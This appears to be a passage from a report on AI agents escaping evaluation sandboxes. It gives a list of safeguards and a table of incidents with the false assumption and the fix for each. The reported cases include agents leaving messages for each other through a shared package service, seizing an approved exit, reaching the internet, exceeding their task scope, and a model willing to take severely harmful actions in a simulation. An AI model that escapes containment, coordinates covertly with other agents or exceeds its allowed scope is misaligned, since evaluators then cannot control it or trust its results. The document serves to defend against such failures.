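- Before the tests begin, the model itself tries to escape under close supervision, ideally inside a second sandbox.
- Evaluators confirm that each task has a solution.
- Prompts state limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") and not as claims about the environment.
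- A monitor watches the run and ends it if the agent leaves the permitted scope.

The fourth rule may matter more than it seems, because many of OpenAI's agents turned to the message board over tasks that no model had solved. Newer models have also improved, but not enough to replace the other layers. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

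| Case | False assumption | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's message boards, May to July | Agents in separate sandboxes had nowhere to leave messages for each other | Remove the shared package service from the sandboxes |
| Break-in at Hugging Face, July | Agents could not take control of the only approved exit | Add independent layers, so that one compromised service doesn't open the internet; monitor every run |
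| OpenAI's training runs | High scores would reinforce only the intended behaviour | Grade how an agent completes a task as well as whether it does |
| OpenAI's escape in September | The strengthened controls left no route to the internet | Pause the model's training until the company has fixed the fault |
| Anthropic's four incidents | The tests had no internet access | Verify the sandbox before each test, state limits as instructions and monitor live |
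| Claude Cowork | An approved address could serve only its intended purpose | Pass only requests that carry the session's own credential |
| UK AI Security Institute, August | A model with internet access would stay within its task | Decide before the test whether evaluators can detect and halt a run that leaves its scope |
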